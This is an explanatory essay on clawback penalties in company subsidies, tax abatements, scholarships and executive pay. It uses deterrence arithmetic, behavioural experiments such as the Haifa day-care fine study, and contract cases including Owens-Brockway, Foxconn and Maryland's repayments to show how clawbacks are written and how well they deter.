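# Clawback Penalties for Broken Conditional Commitments and How Well They Deter

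## What is a clawback, and how does it differ from a fine?

A clawback is the recovery of a benefit from someone who broke a condition attached to it. Governments write clawbacks into grants and tax breaks for companies, public bodies attach them to scholarships, and company boards use them to take back executives' bonuses. The word is also used more loosely. The lawyers who unwound Bernard Madoff's fraud, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money, "clawed back" billions from people who had profited, some of whom had done nothing wrong. In the narrower sense that bears on promise-keeping, a clawback enforces a conditional commitment, which is a promise to do or refrain from something if a stated condition holds or in return for a stated benefit.

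Suppose a state wants a factory and pays a company $10 million when they sign a deal. The company promises to employ 500 people at the site within five years. After five years, it employs 300. The contract scales repayment to the shortfall, so the company, which is 200 jobs short, owes back 40 percent of the grant, or $4 million.

### The parts of a clawback

The state can get its $4 million only if the deal has a benefit, a condition, a period, a way to measure compliance, a trigger, an amount to repay and someone to collect it. Here, the benefit is the grant and the condition is the 500 jobs. Benefits often take other forms, such as cheap land, a loan or a tax break.

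A government can easily forget to specify how long a firm must stay. Yonkers, New York, sold Otis Elevator a parcel of land valued at $16 million for $500,000. Some years later, another firm took over Otis and announced that it would close the Yonkers plant. The city sued for a share of its investment and lost because it had never put in writing how long Otis had to stay (Zaretsky 1994, *Are States Giving Away the Store?*, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis).

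Jobs are hard to measure because officials must decide whether to count every job at the site or only those that exist because of the grant, how long a job must last, and whether a badly paid job counts as much as a well-paid one. Zaretsky lists these among the problems that made officials wary of clawbacks. Peters (1993), in *Clawbacks and the Administration of Economic Development Policy in the Midwest*, found that clawbacks were in reasonably wide use across the region's big grant and loan programmes, but that there was little agreement on how to judge whether a firm had met its jobs target.

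The trigger is the event that makes repayment due. In the simplest case it is the shortfall at the end of year five; in other deals it is the closure of the plant or a move out of state. However, most of the programme directors in Peters's study thought that ordinary business risk should be considered when deciding whether to demand money back, so a company that missed its target in a recession might owe nothing.

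The simplest way to set the repayment is in proportion to the shortfall. Zaretsky describes state loans that become grants if the firm creates the promised jobs. A firm that creates 70 percent of them repays 30 percent of the loan. *Key Reforms*, a guide from Good Jobs First, an American group that monitors company subsidies, gives the same rule for small misses and a harsher one for departures, where the government may demand the whole subsidy with interest. Some agreements demand everything back even after the company has delivered part of what it promised. The tax lawyer Boch (2015) treats this as a problem in *Owens-Brockway, VWS, and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks After Partial Performance*. Under the proportional rule, each missing job costs the company $20,000, so it still has a reason to create the 301st. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the grant gives a company that knows it will fall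 short of 500 jobs no reason to keep even 300. Anything a government demands beyond the benefit and interest on it is a surcharge.

The body that collects a clawback has to notice the breach, send the bill and, if the company refuses to pay, sue. In a subsidy deal, that body may well be the agency that recruited the company.

### Fines, damages, bonds and other neighbours

In *Adding a Stick to the Carrot*, an early paper on the subject, Ledebur and Woodward (1990) discuss clawbacks alongside penalties, recisions and recalibrations. A recision cancels the deal and a recalibration reduces future payments. Both affect money the state has not yet paid, whereas a clawback requires the company to repay money it has had for years and has probably spent.

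The most important difference between a clawback and a fine is that a clawback without a surcharge can cost the recipient no more than the benefit plus interest, while a legislature can set a fine as high as the law allows. A clawback also applies only to someone who has accepted a benefit, whereas a legislature can fine a firm that never received public money.

Contract damages are based on the injured party's loss. The two sides can agree on the sum in advance, as "liquidated damages", but American courts limit what they can set. Furton's *The Use of Penalty Clauses in Location Incentive Agreements*, a law-review note from the mid-1990s, sets out the usual rule that the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss, and that a court will void an unreasonably large one as a penalty. Furton wanted courts to drop the rule for location incentive agreements, since a state and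 a car manufacturer hardly need protection from their own bargain. Under the rule as it stands, a clause that returns the grant is probably more likely to hold up in court than one designed to deter a breach.

Disgorgement is measured by the wrongdoer's profit from the breach. Suppose the company in the plain case saved $6 million over the five years by leaving 200 posts empty. Disgorgement would take that $6 million, regardless of what the state had paid or lost. The US Supreme Court restated the principle on 4 June 2026 in *Sripetch v. SEC*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sought more than $4.1 million from a man who had run fraudulent penny-stock schemes. He argued that the agency had no evidence that investors had lost anything, according to Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*. The Court held unanimously that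 the SEC need not prove such a loss (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, 2026).

The line between recovery and punishment remains contested. In *Sripetch*, the Supreme Court warned the SEC against seeking penalties under the guise of disgorgement, as Goodwin's *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of SEC’s Disgorgement Authority in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) stresses. Yet in *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Court had treated disgorgement as a penalty for procedural purposes, as the legal reference site FindLaw notes. A court may therefore treat a payment as a penalty even if it is called "recovery".

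Two more tools change who holds the money while the commitment is pending. With a performance bond, the company provides money or a guarantee in advance and loses it if it breaks the commitment. With pay-after-performance, the state releases the benefit only once the company has met the condition. The table applies all six tools to the plain case.

| Tool | Who holds the money before the breach | What the company loses after it |
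|---|---|---|
| Clawback | The company, since the day of signing | $4 million of the grant, perhaps with interest |
| Fixed fine | The company; the money is its own | A set sum, whatever the size of the grant |
| Contract damages | The company; the money is its own | The state's loss, so far as the state can prove it |
| Disgorgement | Nobody; the profit comes from the breach | The $6 million it saved by not hiring |
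| Performance bond | The state, or a guarantor such as a bank | The deposit or the guaranteed sum |
| Pay-after-performance | The state | $4 million that it never receives |

On paper, the first and last rows are equivalent. If the state pays $20,000 for each job the company has created, the company ends up with $6 million, the same as under the clawback. *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, by the legal economists De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, illustrates this with a builder's contract. A price of $100 with $9 off for lateness equals a price of $91 with a $9 bonus for finishing on time, provided that the client always checks. If the client checks only one job in ten, the deduction or bonus must be ten times as large to give the same incentive. The risk then falls on builders who finish late under the deduction, but on those who finish on time under the bonus.

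A clawback also favours the company by default, because the company keeps everything if nobody checks. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci call this kind of payment an "annullable carrot", which stands unless somebody checks and finds a violation, and describe it as "a threat to take back". Their example is an employer who pays above the market rate and dismisses anyone caught shirking, but a grant with a clawback fits the definition. A bond that the state returns only on proof of compliance is the reverse, "a promise to give back". Pay-after-performance favours the state by default too, so the company has a strong incentive to get its jobs counted.

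American states have tended to pay first. When Good Jobs First reviewed 238 major state subsidy programmes in 2012, 178 had a penalty provision of some kind and 41 paid only after companies had performed, which left 19 with little or no recourse. Of the 215 programmes that required companies to report their results, 67 had no independent check on the figures.

Insolvency also weakens clawbacks. Critics told reformers of Furton's generation that a repayment clause is worthless against a bankrupt company, and Furton answered that the government is no worse off than it would have been without the clause. That is true, but a government that held a bond, or had not yet paid, would be much better off.

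### Looking back without being retroactive

When the benefit is a tax break, the clawback is usually a recapture tax, which falls due when a condition fails and recovers earlier tax relief. If a town waives $1 million a year in property tax for a company that promises to stay ten years, and the company leaves after six, the recapture tax is $6 million.

The bill for six past years is not retroactive, because a retroactive law changes the consequences of acts done before the legislature passed it. The company knew the rule when it accepted the first waiver, and its later departure triggers the tax, with the past years used only to calculate the amount. If the town had granted the waivers unconditionally and then voted in year seven to bill the company for them, the new rule would have been retroactive, and whether a court would uphold it is a separate legal question.

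In the early 1990s, General Motors was deciding whether to close its plant in Arlington, Texas, or the one in Ypsilanti, Michigan. Arlington signed a ten-year contract with GM in 1991 that let the city seek recovery of all the taxes it had waived if the company closed the plant within five years. Ypsilanti had waived $13.5 million in property taxes without such a term. GM chose to close the Ypsilanti plant, and the township sued based on the company's assurances about jobs, winning at trial but losing on appeal. If GM had closed the Arlington plant within the five years, a bill from the city would have enforced a condition the company had already accepted, whereas a Michigan statute passed after the closure to recover Ypsilanti's money would have imposed a new one.

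### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on how clawbacks work comes from four types. The simplest is the company subsidy, in which a company receives cash, land or loans in exchange for jobs and investment. Another is the tax break, in which an owner or company pays less tax as long as it meets a condition, such as keeping a plant open or land in farming, and owes a recapture tax if it stops.

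Scholarships with service duties pay a student's fees in return for some years of work afterwards, often teaching or practising medicine where staff are scarce. If the graduate leaves early, the grant typically becomes a debt. Executive pay is different because the executive may have promised nothing and done nothing wrong. The only condition is that the figures behind the bonus were right. The Dodd–Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, required the SEC to make listed companies recover bonuses after a restatement of their accounts, regardless of fault.

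### Recovering the money and deterring the breach

Furton wanted a clause large enough to "deter the company from abandoning the community, or at least fully compensate the taxpayers". A clawback can compensate taxpayers without deterring the company. The company in the earlier example saved $6 million by leaving 200 posts empty. If it repays its $4 million promptly and in full, the state recovers everything the contract entitles it to, but the company is still $2 million better off than if it had kept its word. Charging 5 percent annual interest for five years would add about $1.1 million, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A company that sees this in advance will break the promise and budget for the repayment.

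To deter a company from breaking a condition, the sum it would have to pay must exceed what it gains by doing so, including the costs it saves. The sum must also be larger when the company is less likely to have to pay it. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) derives this result for both rewards and punishments. What a company gains from a breach is not tied to the size of its grant, so a clawback that returns the grant deters only where the grant is larger than the gain.

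Furton's example was the deal that brought a United Airlines maintenance base to Indianapolis in 1991. If United had built nothing and hired nobody, the repayment formulas would have returned the whole package of nearly $300 million. Furton still judged the terms too weak to stop the airline from moving to a place with a richer offer. Furton based this judgment on the contract rather than on an observed departure, but the logic holds because a rival state's incentives can pay off the first state's clawback.

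Recovering a subsidy may not make up for everything lost. South Carolina paid to move 100 families so that BMW could build on the site it wanted, and a refund would not restore the neighbourhood. Furton also counted as losses the teachers not hired and the bus routes not run while a company held the money.

A clawback that deters every broken commitment recovers no money, so the amount collected is a poor measure of how well clawbacks work. If a state reports no repayments for a year, every company may have kept its promises, or the state may not be checking job numbers.

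## How large must a clawback be to deter a broken promise?

Economists answer this question with a theory they first developed for crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, explained crime as an ordinary choice, without a special theory of criminal psychology. A person commits an offence if he expects more satisfaction from it than from using his time and money in other ways. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it probably fits companies with finance departments better than it fits burglars.

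### The firm's calculation

In Becker's model, an offender weights the punishment by the probability of conviction. A firm considering breaking a promise can treat a clawback the same way. The breach gain, G, is the firm's gain from breaking the condition, including the cost it saves. The total repayable, R, is the benefit plus interest and any surcharge. The collection probability, p, is the chance that the state detects the breach, acts on it and gets its money.

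A firm that keeps its promise keeps the benefit. A firm that breaks it has the benefit too, gains G, and pays R with probability p. The benefit is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a firm that cares only about the average outcome keeps its promise when

p × R ≥ G

The size of the grant therefore matters only so far as it raises R.

Suppose a state gives a firm $100 million and the firm promises to keep a plant running for five years. If the firm breaks the promise, it must repay the full amount with 8 percent annual interest, which comes to about $147 million after five years. The state has a 90 percent chance of noticing a breach, a 70 percent chance of acting on a breach it notices, and an 80 percent chance of getting paid if it acts. Multiplying these gives p, the chance that a breach leads to repayment, of only about 0.5.

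Suppose also that breaking the promise would save the firm $90 million in year-five dollars. Its expected repayment is half of $147 million, or about $73.5 million, so it breaks the promise and comes out $16.5 million ahead on average. To deter this, R has to reach about $180 million, which means adding a $33 million surcharge to the grant and interest. Alternatively, if the state improved its collection and succeeded 85 percent of the time at each step, p would rise to 0.61 and the original clause would be just large enough.

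### Gain or harm?

Legal writers usually start from the harm a breach does. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter wrongdoing, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages to compensation if and only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The law review article *Deterrence and Damages* calls the usual formula the "multiplier principle". The penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so a violator with a one-in-four chance of punishment should pay four times the harm. Some scholarship schemes charge triple repayment, which would be the right multiple for a one-in-three chance.

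The two starting points can give very different clawbacks. If closing the plant costs the state $60 million, the multiplier principle sets R at $120 million. The firm then expects to pay $60 million and save $90 million, so it closes the plant. On the harm-based view this outcome is acceptable, because the state recovers its loss on average and the firm is $30 million better off. If the closure costs the state $200 million, the same principle sets R at $400 million, more than twice the amount needed to keep the plant open.

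Becker wrote that if deterrence were all that mattered, a government could raise the probability of conviction close to one and make the punishment exceed the gain. But catching and punishing people costs money, so he asked how many offences a society should tolerate. A state can base the clawback on the harm if it only wants to recover its losses, but if it wants the promise kept, it has to base the clawback on what the recipient gains by breaking it.

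The difficulty is that only the firm knows how much it would gain by breaking its promise. The state gets a clue during negotiations, because a firm that argues for a larger grant by saying the site will be expensive is also describing what it would save by leaving.

### Why not check rarely and charge a fortune?

According to the formula alone, a state could halve p, double R and get the same deterrence with fewer inspectors. Becker showed this for offenders who are indifferent to risk. He put the social cost of a fine at about zero, apart from collection costs, because a fine only moves money from one party to another, whereas prisons are expensive. The cheapest policy would then be to check almost nobody and charge the few who are caught enormous sums.

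Becker himself noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. This problem probably affects clawbacks more than criminal law, because the agency that would send the bill often recruited the company. Suppose the $33 million surcharge in the example makes officials more reluctant, so the chance that they act on a breach falls from 70 to 50 percent. Then p drops to 0.36 and the firm expects to pay about $65 million, less than before the state added the surcharge.

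The firm's assets also limit deterrence, because the firm can lose only what it has left. If it has $110 million in year five, a clawback of $180 million deters no better than one of $110 million. With p at 0.5, the expected cost is $55 million against a gain of $90 million, and raising the clawback in the contract does not change that. If a state had a one-in-twenty chance of collecting, R would need to be $1.8 billion in this example, which very few recipients of a $100 million grant could pay.

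Owners can also deliberately make a recipient less able to pay a clawback, by signing through a subsidiary with few assets or by paying out dividends before the clawback is due. Bankrupt recipients are the extreme case. A performance bond avoids the problem.

### Interest and delay

If the contract requires the firm to repay only the original $100 million, the firm has had a free loan. At 8 percent interest, the use of $100 million for five years is worth $47 million. A firm that never intended to open the plant could sign, wait, repay in full and keep that $47 million, even if the state were certain to collect.

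Charging 8 percent interest closes this gap only for a firm that can borrow at 8 percent. A bank that charged a riskier firm 15 percent would be owed about $201 million after five years, while the state would be owed $147 million. Weak firms therefore gain the most from the loan, and they are also the least likely to be able to repay it.

Interest also needs to run until the firm pays. If interest stops at the breach and the state takes two more years to collect, the $147 million is worth only $126 million in year-five dollars.

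Even with interest, a distant bill may not deter the person who makes the decision. A manager who expects to move on soon might discount the future at 25 percent a year. Suppose he can save $90 million now and the state will collect three years later. At 8 percent interest, the $180 million clawback grows to about $227 million, which is worth only about $116 million to him today. Allowing for the even chance that he never pays, he expects a cost of $58 million, so a clawback just large enough to deter the firm is much too small to deter him. Annual checks with annual repayments would bring the cost closer to the decision and are probably cheaper than a larger surcharge.

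### Honest firms that fail

Some firms try to keep their promises but fail through bad luck. This matters when setting the size of a clawback, because one that makes no allowance for luck penalizes these firms too, and firms consider that risk before they sign.

In the example, the grant is worth $147 million by year five and keeping the promise costs $90 million, so a firm that signs and performs is $57 million ahead. That changes if there is a one-in-five chance that the market collapses after the firm has spent the money, and the state treats the resulting closure like any other breach. With R at $180 million, the expected repayment after a breach is $90 million. The honest firm has a one-in-five chance of facing it, which lowers its expected gain by $18 million to $39 million. A firm that signs intending to break its promise expects to repay $90 million but avoids the $90 million cost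 of performing, so its expected gain is $57 million. Cheating is then the better plan because honest effort no longer removes the risk of the penalty.

If q is the chance of failing despite an honest attempt, the condition becomes

p × (1 − q) × R ≥ G

When q is one in five, R has to rise to $225 million. The honest firm is then only $34.5 million ahead, and the cheat does no better. As q grows, the clawback needed to deter breach takes more from honest firms. Once q passes about 39 percent in this example, any clawback large enough to deter breach would leave honest firms better off refusing the grant. Small firms would drop out earlier, since even when q is one in five they face a one-in-ten chance of a $225 million bill that could ruin them.

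Excusing firms that break their promises through bad luck would solve this if the state could identify them. Most of the programme directors in Peters's study wanted to take ordinary business risk into account, and the arithmetic supports this. But every firm that breaks its promise has a reason to blame the market. If half of the cheats avoided the penalty that way, p would halve, and R would have to double to compensate.

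### Partial breach

Proportional and all-or-nothing repayment have different effects on how much of its promise a firm chooses to keep. Take the company from the first section, which received $10 million for 500 jobs, filled 300 posts and saved $6 million by leaving 200 empty. Suppose that the loss from filling each of those 200 posts ranges from almost nothing to $60,000 over the five years, spread evenly across the posts, and that the other 300 pay for themselves. The example leaves out interest to keep the numbers simple.

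| Repayment rule | Jobs if the state always collects | Jobs if it collects half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, $20,000 per missing job | 367 | 333 |
| All-or-nothing, $10 million for any shortfall | 500 | 300 |

Under the proportional rule, the company fills a post if doing so would lose it less than the expected repayment for leaving it empty. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it compares the cost of filling all the posts with the total expected repayment. Filling them all costs $6 million, so the company does so if the state is certain to collect the $10 million repayment. If the state collects only half the time, the expected repayment is $5 million and the company fills none.

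All-or-nothing repayment is therefore the stronger deterrent where the state collects reliably, but the weaker one where it doesn't. It also heavily penalizes companies that narrowly miss their target. A company that had 495 jobs would owe $10 million instead of $100,000, so it would have a strong reason to inflate the count.

Deterrence weakens more gradually under the proportional rule, but a clawback of $20,000 per job is too small to get every job filled. If the state expects to collect half of what it charges, it would have to charge $120,000 for each missing job, six times what it paid. Good Jobs First's mixed approach, which keeps the harsher rule for departures, seems a reasonable compromise because small shortfalls are often bad luck, while leaving is a decision that usually comes with a large breach gain.

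Clawbacks can also push a breach into a form that is harder to catch. *Clawbacks and Earnings Management* (Levine and Smith, 2019) models a manager whose bonus depends on an interim profit figure. He can inflate it through accounting estimates or by changing how he runs the business, for example by putting off spending. In the model, stronger clawbacks sometimes moved him from one method to the other, and sometimes led him to manipulate earnings when he would have been honest under a weak clawback. The numerical analysis suggested that strong clawbacks did not reduce manipulation overall. These results come from simulated data, so they don't show how often this happens. The same thing could happen with a job subsidy if officials counted posts and ignored wages, since the company could meet its target with the cheapest posts that qualify.

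### When a fine becomes a price

The analysis so far assumes that only money keeps a firm to its word. A well-known experiment suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. When a parent was late, a teacher had to stay behind, and the contract did not specify any consequence for lateness.

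The researchers recorded late pick-ups for four weeks. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and none at the other four. The fine was 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, for a delay of ten minutes or more, and the centre added it to the monthly bill. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. After twelve weeks, the researchers removed the late pick-up fine.

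Late pick-ups doubled at the average fined centre, from 8.0 a week before the fine to 16.4 while it was in force, and rose to 18.7 a week in the four weeks after it ended. At the centres without a fine, the average fell from 10.0 to 8.3.

Weak enforcement can't explain this, because teachers already wrote down the names of late parents, so nobody could expect to go unnoticed. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two other explanations and say they cannot rule out either with their data. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they didn't know what the owner might do to someone who was often late, and she might even have excluded the child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. The other is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

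The information explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine ended, since parents had no reason to forget what they had learned about the owner. To explain the same thing with norms, the researchers had to add a rule, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

The formula also needs a term, N, for everything other than the repayment that discourages a breach, such as guilt, reputation and the fear of some unspecified response. The promise is kept when p × R + N ≥ G. A new penalty that leaves N unchanged can only help. In Haifa, the fine seems to have reduced N by more than 10 shekels' worth for many parents, so a penalty too small to deter was worse than none.

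Gneezy and Rustichini saw something similar when they paid people to answer questions from an IQ test. Those who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who received only the flat fee.

Larger and better-designed fines have reduced lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a big enough fine would do so, and a French case supports them. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, began to fine parents who collected children late from its 32 leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin report in *La construction d'une sanction* (2014) that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

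The French fine grew with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Officials had also consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. All the centres also adopted the fine at once, leaving no comparison group. The parents may also have differed from those in Haifa, since only about 0.6 percent of pick-ups in Asnières were late before the fine, compared with roughly 5 percent at the Haifa centres.

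The Haifa result may also be less general than its fame suggests. When researchers later described the day-care situation to online respondents, a fine made them less willing to be late, and they returned to their earlier answers once it ended. Answers about imagined lateness are weaker evidence than records of real pick-ups, but the Haifa study covered only ten centres in one part of the city.

I expect crowding out to be a smaller problem for company subsidies. Otis in Yonkers and General Motors in Ypsilanti had no written duty to stay or repay, and both closed their plants. Whatever goodwill or embarrassment they felt was too weak to keep them there, so a clawback would have had little to displace. The risk is greater where the recipient feels a real obligation, as a young doctor with a service scholarship might. Even then, a repayment that exceeds the gain from breach after allowing for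 p would deter the doctor if the clawback removed that sense of obligation.

### Does taking money back hurt more than withholding it?

A clawback might deter better than the formula implies, because people tend to mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. Psychologists call this loss aversion. If it applies here, a bonus paid upfront that can be clawed back should motivate people more than the same bonus paid at the end.

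Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, tested a clawback at a Chinese electronics manufacturer. Some workers could earn a bonus by meeting production targets. Others learned that they had provisionally received the bonus and would lose part of it whenever they missed a target. Both versions raised output. Among teams, the clawback raised it by about 1 percent more than the ordinary bonus, and the difference lasted throughout the experiment.

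An experiment with schoolteachers in Chicago Heights, Illinois, came closer to a real clawback. Fryer, Levitt, List and colleagues gave some teachers money at the start of the year, which they had to pay back if their pupils did not improve enough. Other teachers could earn a bonus at the end of the year. A 2012 working paper reported large maths gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for pupils whose teachers were paid first. The published version, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (2022), added a second wave of the experiment, in which the effect vanished. Across both waves, the gain was 0.124 standard deviations when teachers were paid first and a statistically insignificant 0.051 when the bonus came at the end.

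Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A Reassessment of the Potential for Loss-Framed Incentive Contracts to Increase Productivity*, pooled the experiments on loss framing and found that it raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in the laboratory but only 0.02 in the field. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive laboratory results. In their own experiment the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, detectable only among the roughly one in five workers who preferred the loss-framed contract.

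A state should therefore not count on loss aversion to make up for a clawback that is too small, especially since these experiments tested workers and teachers, not company boards. Most of Ferraro and Tracy's workers also preferred to earn the bonus at the end. If companies feel the same way, a state that insists on a clawback may have to offer a larger grant to get them to sign.

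## How are clawback terms written into subsidy contracts?

After a company and a state agree on the size of a grant, they still have to decide when the company must repay it and how much. These choices determine how well the clawback protects public money, but each also burdens a company that intends to meet its commitments.

### What the state counts

Most subsidy deals count jobs, but Area Development's *Clawback Provisions* (2017), a guide for firms choosing a site, recommends a target based on total wages, which a company can report on forms it already sends to the labor department. A wage target also discourages low-paid jobs, but a company might meet it by hiring a few highly paid engineers when the town wanted 500 jobs.

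The guide tells companies to promise a building rather than an amount of investment, because a well-managed project may cost only 95 percent of the estimate and the company would then owe money for spending less than it promised. It also advises them to accept a target for wages or for investment, but not both, because a second target gives an honest company another way to fail.

Wisconsin used both in 2017, when it offered the Taiwanese electronics firm Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years for a factory with 13,000 jobs. Smathers's *Outfoxed or Conning Ourselves?* (2021) compares the contract with the rules in Ohio and Michigan. Foxconn could earn up to $192.9 million a year for its investment, but the credit shrank if the company missed that year's jobs target. With 4,160 workers against a target of 5,200, it would get 80 percent, or $154.3 million. Tying the credit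 to jobs made sense because a credit for investment alone could have paid for a highly automated factory, and Foxconn's chief executive had said he wanted to automate. But the early targets were low. Smathers calculates that 520 workers could have been enough for a full year's investment credit, or about $370,000 per worker.

The contract also has to define what it means to leave. In 1999, the city of Charlotte, Michigan, gave the glass manufacturer Owens-Brockway a 12-year property tax abatement for upgrading its plant and keeping at least 130 jobs there. The agreement defined closing as removing "substantially all" of the production facilities and eliminating substantially all the jobs. In May 2010, the company stopped making bottles, dismissed almost everyone and began sending equipment to its other plants. It then argued that it had not closed the plant, because 70 to 85 percent of the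 equipment, measured by original cost, was still there.

The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected this argument in *Owens-Brockway Glass Container Inc v. State Tax Commission* (2014). One furnace accounted for $17 million of the original $33 million, and an expert testified that moving it would destroy it, so on the company's reading the plant could never close. In another filing, the company had also valued everything left at the site at $250,000. A test based on production, like the one in Wisconsin's law for Foxconn, would probably have avoided the argument. Under that law, the company would lose its right to further credits if it stopped operating for 12 months.

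### Who reports and who checks

The weakest arrangement relies on the company to report its own compliance. Under Iowa's current code, a business in one of the state's incentive programmes certifies each year that it is complying with its agreement. Wisconsin's 2012 contract with the retailer Kohl's required little more than an affidavit and a statement of business activities.

The Foxconn contract was much stricter. The company had to submit payroll and spending reports and a copy of its quarterly unemployment insurance filing, and to hire an accountant chosen by the state's development agency. The insurance filing is useful because a company that listed fake workers on it would be lying to another agency and would probably owe more insurance tax.

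Wisconsin needed the extra evidence because its law required the agency to verify Foxconn's numbers but did not specify how. Smathers cites a 2017 state audit that found the agency's awards over five years had created 16,393 fewer jobs than its documents reported. An honest company has to do some paperwork and pay an accountant to have its numbers checked, but the burden is very small when the state accepts existing forms.

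### How long the promise lasts and what excuses a breach

A state that wants a lasting benefit will ask the company to stay after the subsidy ends. Ohio's job creation tax credit requires companies to remain for seven years, or for three years after the credits stop. An earlier version of the law required them to stay for twice the length of the credit.

Long periods are hard on honest companies because they leave more time for bad luck. A company with a 5 percent chance each year of having to close has a 23 percent chance of closing within five years and 40 percent within ten. In the earlier example of sizing a clawback, honest firms did better to refuse the grant once the chance of failure passed about 39 percent.

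Contracts can allow for this by giving companies more time or by letting good years make up for bad ones. Foxconn had 180 days to correct a shortfall in jobs, and the state could not reclaim money for missing jobs in roughly the first four years. The company could also carry forward up to 3,000 jobs above the minimum. If it had employed 6,000 people from 2020, when the minimum was 1,300, it could have stayed at 6,000 for six years after the minimum rose to 6,500, using 500 of the carried-forward jobs each year. Carrying jobs forward seems better designed than a plain delay, because a company has to earn it by hiring early, while a delay also benefits a company that never intends to hire.

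Other terms excuse the breach altogether. Area Development's guide recommends a clause for events beyond the company's control, such as hurricanes. Ohio's law requires officials to consider "market conditions", and the state's contracts commonly define these by consecutive months of decline in manufacturing, as measured by the Federal Reserve. Companies are much less tempted to blame the market for every failure when the contract uses a published index. However, the index doesn't help a company that loses its own customers while the rest of the industry does well.

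Ohio's regulations treat a company as having "substantially" met its jobs target if it reaches half of it, so a company that promised 500 jobs and created 250 would owe nothing. Good Jobs First found that 178 state programmes had penalties in 2012, and that exceptions or official discretion weakened them in 84 of those programmes.

### Proportional repayment in Maryland

Maryland publishes what it takes back from companies. The list of 14 January 2026, the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Clawbacks* (2026), includes Under Armour, the sportswear company, which received $2 million in fiscal year 2019. The company fell 344 jobs short, and the state charged $4,000 for each missing job:

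344 × $4,000 = $1,376,000

Under Armour had already repaid $1,264,000 under a clawback in 2022, so the state collected the remaining $112,000 in fiscal year 2025. At $4,000 a job, the first payment covered 316 missing jobs and the second covered 28 more. At that rate, the whole grant would correspond to 500 jobs, which suggests that the company filled 156 and kept $624,000.

Proportional repayment is the mildest rule for an honest company, which has to return only the subsidy for jobs it didn't create. But the company may have already spent that money on space and equipment for the workers it didn't hire.

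Maryland has charged other companies on different terms, even within the same programme. Sinclair Broadcasting repaid all of its $1.3 million, with $166,720 in interest. Mosaic Learning, which blamed the pandemic for missing its targets, repaid its full $300,000, but the state waived the interest. A company that fell three jobs short on a $100,000 award repaid a proportional share with interest. The sum for Under Armour is exactly $4,000 per job, with nothing added. These differences may come from the contracts or from officials' discretion. If officials decide, an honest company can't know when it signs how much it would owe if it failed.

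### Full repayment after partial performance

Owens-Brockway kept its promise in Charlotte for more than ten of the twelve years. But the agreement made it liable to refund all the abated taxes if it closed early, and the trial court ordered it to pay $4,015,875. A refund prorated to the 20 months left in the term would have been about $560,000.

Boch, who took the companies' side, argues that such a clause is backwards because the amount owed grows each year as the company receives more tax relief, while the city's loss from an early closure shrinks. A company that left a day before the end would owe the most, despite having done almost no harm. In Boch's view, Charlotte received a windfall because it got about 85 percent of the benefits it had bargained for and then all its money back.

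The Court of Appeals upheld the clause as a reasonable estimate of damages. The harm from a closure was hard to calculate because it depended on where the dismissed workers lived and how they spent their wages. The company had also planned to close the plant in the late 1990s, and the court thought returning $4 million was not excessive for a company that had since made about $57 million there.

The profit is a weak argument for the size of the bill because it doesn't show what the city lost. Charlotte's better argument is that the company had accepted the clause and had the use of the money for years. The clause covered only the abated taxes, not interest. If the relief came in 11 equal yearly amounts, 5 percent interest would have added about $1.2 million, so part of the supposed windfall was in effect interest on a loan.

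Owens-Brockway also claimed that a repayment bill that grows each year encourages companies to leave early. The court replied that a well-run company earns more the longer it stays. A simpler answer is that each extra year adds only that year's tax savings to the bill, so a company that will leave before the end of the term anyway loses nothing by waiting. The pressure to stay is greatest near the end, when a little more time cancels the whole debt. Owens-Brockway could have avoided the $4 million bill by operating for another 20 months, but it closed anyway, perhaps because the plant was worn out or because it expected to win in court.

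The suburb of Westlake, Ohio, had a less carefully written agreement. In 1998, it exempted VWS, later called VSM Sewing, from half the property tax on a new building for 15 years, on the condition that the company's payroll tax reach 80 percent of a projected amount. The company met that condition every year from 1999 to 2008, then closed the site and moved its headquarters out of Ohio. Westlake demanded all the exempted taxes, $359,913.

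Like the Otis agreement in Yonkers, the agreement in *Westlake v. VWS, Inc* (2014) didn't state how long the company had to stay. The trial court found no breach, but two of the three judges on the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed. They regarded the 15-year term as fundamental to the bargain and noted that state law made the agreement binding until the exemption ended. The third judge thought the contract was ambiguous and objected that the majority had read into it a promise the parties hadn't written.

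The majority also said it would not have allowed full repayment if the company had tried in good faith but missed the payroll threshold in a bad year, though it treated abandoning the site differently. This distinction protects an honest company that shrinks, but not one that has to close. If a company is forced out after ten years, full repayment turns its tax break into an expensive loan that comes due when the company is least able to repay it.

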